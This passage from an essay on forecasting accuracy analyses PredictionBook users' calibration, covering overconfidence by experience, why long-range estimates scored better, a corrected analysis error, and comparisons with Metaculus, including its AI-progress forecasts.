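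He doesn't make the suggested comparison in the essay, but Grace made one with her own thousand predictions. For the 630 that were mostly about things other than her own behaviour, her probabilities were off by an average of 2.95 percentage points. Adding the 370 about her own behaviour raised the average error to 6.25 points. She was broadly overconfident about her own behaviour, and she mostly didn't do things she had given a 40% chance of doing.

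One explanation Grace considers for her errors is that a forecaster who likes being right has a reason to make the prediction come true. If you give yourself a 40% chance of finishing a task, finishing it makes you look wrong, so you become less likely to finish. You should then lower the number, which weakens your motive further. Grace tries to find a probability that is still correct after she writes it down. For example, if stating a probability p makes your real chance 0.2 + 0.5p, the only consistent answer is 40%. Stating 80% would raise the real chance to 60%, which helps you finish the task but worsens your calibration. Grace doubts that this explains all her errors, because her lowest estimates were fine.

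The objection has little force for most of Gwern's predictions. He had no influence over the plot of an *Evangelion* film or the survival of a Google product, so accuracy is a fair test of those predictions. The objection does matter for his predictions about finishing his own essays, where an optimistic probability might have been worth entering even if it turned out wrong.

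## What the site's forecasts show about calibration

Two studies cover everyone who made public estimates on PredictionBook, not just unusually keen forecasters like Gwern. The blogger niplav published the first, *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, in 2020 and later rewrote it. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, adapted niplav's code for the second in 2021. Both studies pool all subjects, so an estimate about general AI counts the same as one about an election or a user's weight.

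Dillon collected 47,548 estimates by 1,846 users on 14,033 predictions. One user made 4,301 estimates, and 615 users made only one each. The 76 users with more than 100 estimates each made 68% of the total, so any average over all the estimates mostly describes them.

### Experience and overconfidence

Users who made more estimates had better Brier scores.

| Estimates per user | Users | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Overconfidence |
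|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 47.8% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 0.133 | 38.8% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 31.2% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 0.138 | 22.2% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 0.138 | 11.2% |
| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 5.6% |

The fourth column gives the score each group would expect if its probabilities were exactly right, so it measures how confident the estimates were. A calibrated user who always says 90% would expect a score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and one who always says 80% would expect 0.16. All six groups are near 0.13, about what a calibrated user would expect by always saying 85%. Newcomers were as confident as veterans, but they either knew less or chose harder predictions. Among users with fewer than five estimates, events given 80% to 90% happened only 50% to 60% of the time.

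A score of 0.245 is barely better than always guessing 50%. Among users with ten or fewer estimates, about 41% of predictions came true, and always guessing 41% would have scored better, at 0.242.

The site as a whole did much better than a constant guess. In the comments under niplav's study, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere calculated that 37.7% of PredictionBook's predictions came true. Always guessing 37.7% would score 0.377 × 0.623, or 0.235. The average score over all the estimates in niplav's data was 0.161, nearly a third lower. Sempere meant to count each prediction once, but an error in the posted code makes it average over estimates instead. The 37.7% is still the right figure for this comparison because the 0.161 is also an average over estimates.

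Dillon borrowed the overconfidence measure from Metaculus. It is how far you would have to move all of a group's estimates towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score. Let r be the probability a user gave to what actually happened, so that a 10% estimate on something that didn't happen counts as 90%. Then

overconfidence = 1 − Σ(r − ½) / (2 Σ(r − ½)²).

Suppose a user always says 90% and is right 70% of the time. The average of r − ½ is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the average of (r − ½)² is also 0.16, so the overconfidence is 1 − 0.16/0.32, or 50%. Moving 90% halfway to 50% gives 70%, which matches how often the user is right. At 100% overconfidence, the user would do best to say 50% every time, and at 200%, to say 10% instead of 90%. A negative figure means underconfidence.

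Correcting for overconfidence lowers a 90% estimate to about 71% for users with one estimate and to 88% for users with over 100. It improves the first group's score from 0.245 to 0.220 and the second group's from 0.153 to 0.152. The gap between the groups shrinks from 0.092 to 0.068, so overconfidence explains only about a quarter of it.

Calibration also varied a lot between users, which the group figures don't show. Among users with over 100 estimates, the median overconfidence was 4.3%. The mean was higher, at 7.4%, because some users were far more overconfident than the rest. Few were underconfident.

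### Does practice help?

People who are good at forecasting may enjoy it more and stay longer, so the table can't show whether practice improves forecasting. Dillon therefore compared the first and last 50 estimates of each user who made over 100. The average Brier score went from 0.153 to 0.156 and overconfidence from 7.0% to 7.9%, so neither improved.

These users may have moved on to harder predictions, so Dillon also scored everyone's estimates on the same predictions. Everyone's scores worsened more than the frequent users' did, from 0.147 to 0.156, and their overconfidence rose from 9.5% to 13.4%. The frequent users' scores were slightly worse than everyone else's at the start and level with them at the end.

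One reviewer suggested that people might learn most of what there is to learn in their first ten estimates. For users with at least 50, the average score improved from 0.159 in the first ten to 0.153 in the next forty. But everyone's score on the same predictions also improved, from 0.145 to 0.142, so the relative gain was only 0.003. This is weak evidence that practice helps. The test is also a poor one, because many users came to the site with experience, and many early predictions were still open when users made their last estimates, so they couldn't yet have learned much from them.

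Most users also didn't revise their forecasts. Dillon counted 9,230 updates to earlier estimates, and three users made 51% of them. Updating was not associated with better scores, but so few people did it that the data are weak evidence about whether it helps.

### Why long-range estimates score better

You would expect it to be harder to predict events five years away than events next month. PredictionBook's scores go the other way.

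| Time horizon | Estimates | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 10.4% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 10.4% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 8.2% |

The gap between the actual score and the calibrated one hardly changes, from 0.024 in the top row to 0.022 in the bottom one. Almost all of the improvement comes from people giving more extreme probabilities at long range, which the outcomes justified. This suggests the long-range predictions were easier. Dillon checked whether more experienced users had made them, but the mix of users was similar at every horizon.

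This is probably a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when you combine the groups. Suppose estimates on a close election score 0.24 a year ahead and 0.16 a week ahead, while estimates on whether a country will leave the United Nations score 0.04 a year ahead and 0.01 a week ahead. Lower scores are better, so both kinds of estimate are worse a year ahead. But if 90% of the one-week estimates are about elections and 90% of the one-year estimates are about the United Nations, the average score is 0.145 a week ahead and 0.06 a year ahead.

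niplav tested for this by making three comparisons:

- **Between forecasts.** niplav compared every estimate with every other, whatever it was about. On PredictionBook, longer-range estimates were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of −0.02 between range and Brier score. Each extra year went with an improvement of only about 0.003.
- **Between questions.** niplav averaged the estimates on each prediction and compared predictions that stayed open for different lengths of time. Longer ones again scored better, by about 0.008 per year, with a correlation of −0.05.
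- **Within questions.** niplav compared early and late estimates on the same prediction. Here the trend reversed, and estimates improved as the outcome got nearer.

Only the last comparison tells us about foresight, because it compares estimates of the same prediction. It used the 849 predictions with at least ten estimates, and on average an estimate scored about 0.0025 worse for each day further from the outcome. It is believable that earlier estimates score worse, but not by this much. At that rate an estimate made a year earlier would score 0.9 worse, and niplav acknowledges that the fitted lines soon go above 1, the worst possible Brier score. Before niplav excluded predictions with few estimates, the average slope was a nonsensical 1.37 per day, because two estimates entered seconds apart can produce an enormous slope.

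niplav also tried to find the range at which forecasts become no better than chance. One type of curve put it at 18 years for PredictionBook and another at under two hours, so the data can't answer that question.

The long-range scores may also look good because niplav measured range up to the date when someone judged the prediction, which could be long after the event. For example, an accurate prediction about the following week would look like a successful four-year forecast if nobody judged it for four years. Dillon adapted the same code, so the same problem may affect the table above. Neither study reports how often judgments were late.

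### The mistake in the first version

niplav's original analysis sorted estimates into buckets by range, calculated one Brier score for each bucket and correlated those scores with the buckets' average ranges. For Metaculus, this gave a correlation of about −0.2, which niplav called "quite formidable". It implied that Metaculus forecasters were noticeably better at predicting the distant future.

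Sempere recalculated the correlations without buckets and got about +0.02 for Metaculus. PredictionBook's correlation stayed negative, at −0.02. Grouping had distorted the result because it gives every bucket equal weight. If one bucket holds 5,000 estimates made a month ahead and another 12 made three years ahead, the 12 count as much as the 5,000, even if they were lucky guesses. Averaging also removes the scatter among individual estimates, which makes a weak relationship look strong. With only two buckets, the correlation must be exactly 1 or −1 unless their scores are equal, because a straight line always fits two points.

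Sempere also suggested a better way to adjust for difficulty, by subtracting each prediction's average Brier score from the score of every estimate on it. With that adjustment, estimates made further ahead scored worse on both sites, though the effect was very small.

niplav repeated Sempere's calculation, got the same answer and rewrote nearly the whole study, also replacing an obscure programming language with Python so that other people could check the work. The revised version thanks Sempere for finding a "fatal flaw". When LessWrong later reviewed the best posts of 2020, niplav recommended leaving this one out, partly because it had contained large mistakes and might still contain some.

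### Events happened less often than people said

Dillon's calibration graphs also show that events tended to happen less often than people predicted, whatever probability they gave. This pattern is stronger for long-range forecasts.

This differs from overconfidence. Someone whose estimates are all ten points too high is overconfident when they say 80%, which should have been 70%, but underconfident when they say 20%, which should have been 10%. The two errors partly cancel in the overconfidence measure. Long-range estimates were more often low, so this also helps explain why measured overconfidence falls for longer-range forecasts.

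To measure the bias, Dillon fitted a straight-line correction to half of the data from users with at least 25 estimates and tested it on the other half. The correction turns a 70% estimate into 64% for events less than a year away, 53% for one to three years, 54% for three to five and 49% beyond five. It shouldn't be used as a formula, and Dillon advises treating it with caution. It turns a 10% estimate for an event more than five years away into −2%, and the corrected long-range estimates still weren't well calibrated. There is also little data at the high end of the long-range graph, with only 134 estimates of 70% or more for events beyond five years.

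Dillon mainly suggests that people neglected base rates. Most predictions on the site were that something would happen, and when an event sounds plausible and has plenty of time to occur, a probability below 10% feels too low. Dillon reports feeling this reluctance too. When users listed every possible outcome, such as a full set of ranges for the oil price, their probabilities usually added up to about 100%, so they couldn't all be too high. Predicting the same event with several deadlines would make the pattern look stronger.

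Another possible cause is that people say 50% when they have no idea, although well under half of predictions come true. If that were the main cause, estimates of 50% would probably be more common for long-range predictions, but they were slightly less common.

### Comparison with Metaculus

PredictionBook's record is hard to compare with that of Metaculus, which seems the obvious benchmark, because the two sites published different data. PredictionBook showed every user's estimate. Metaculus's public data gave only the "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, with at most 101 values per question. Such a median is usually more accurate than a typical user's forecast, because individual errors partly cancel. The sites also judge outcomes differently. Moderators settle questions on Metaculus, whereas any PredictionBook user could judge a prediction.

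Even the ranking of the two sites depends on the method. niplav got a Brier score of 0.161 for PredictionBook and 0.171 for Metaculus (lower is better), but Dillon's figures for horizons under a year put Metaculus ahead, at 0.151 to PredictionBook's 0.162. niplav counted up to 101 values for each of 557 questions, while Dillon used 798 questions and took one average per question at each horizon. Dillon had already argued in the comments, and niplav agreed, that niplav's 45,000 or so Metaculus data points were not separate forecasts, since the median hardly moves from one to the next.

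Dillon's Metaculus scores get worse as the forecast range increases, from 0.151 for forecasts under a year to 0.167 and 0.169 in the two longer-range groups. The community prediction was underconfident by around 30%, on the same measure by which PredictionBook users were overconfident. But Metaculus's long-range forecasts had the same upward bias, with events happening less often than the community expected.

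niplav later got access to Metaculus's full data, with 228,872 forecasts on 916 questions, and most of the earlier findings held up. Forecasts on the same question still improved as its outcome approached. Before running the analysis, niplav entered 40 predictions about the results on PredictionBook and did slightly worse than someone saying 50% to all of them.

### Scores for AI alone

Nobody seems to have published a score for PredictionBook's AI predictions alone. niplav considered sorting the site's predictions by their titles but decided it wasn't worth the effort.

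*Iqisa*, a software library that niplav began in 2022, puts forecasts from different sites into one format. It includes about 64,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and about 3.9 million from the Good Judgment Project. The data still need cleaning because, as niplav warns, some forecasts date from after the outcome. PredictionBook supplies few of these forecasts, but its long-range ones are hard to replace. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions that could be scored five years before they resolved.

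Metaculus does sort its questions by subject. Mühlbacher and Scoblic (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, scored its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, which had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The community prediction scored 0.207. Metaculus's own weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records and moves the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

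They replied to a claim that the site's AI forecasts were "near chance" by arguing that 0.207 may be a good score if the questions are hard. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a worse score on any question whose probability is between 30% and 70%. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 on the site's AI questions nearly a quarter of the time.

The point about luck is fair, but the baseline was a constant 50% forecast. Sempere put the share of yes outcomes across Metaculus as a whole at 31.6%. If the AI questions were similar, always forecasting 31.6% would have given a Brier score of 0.216. The community forecast was only slightly better than that, and the weighted forecast was clearly better.

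The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Mühlbacher and Scoblic scored these by averaging the Brier scores for every possible cutoff, as if the forecaster had answered a yes-or-no question about each one. The community got 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who spread their probability evenly over the allowed range.

None of this shows whether Metaculus users forecast AI better than PredictionBook users. Mühlbacher and Scoblic averaged the community's score over the whole life of each question, so a forecast that stood for a year counted far more than one that stood for a day. On PredictionBook, an estimate entered the day before the outcome counts as much as one entered a year before. The two sites' users also answered different questions.

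Some evidence also suggests that the bias in PredictionBook's pooled data doesn't carry over to AI. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. PredictionBook's data suggest that things happen less often than people expect, but a forecaster who lowered their benchmark forecasts for that reason would have made them less accurate.
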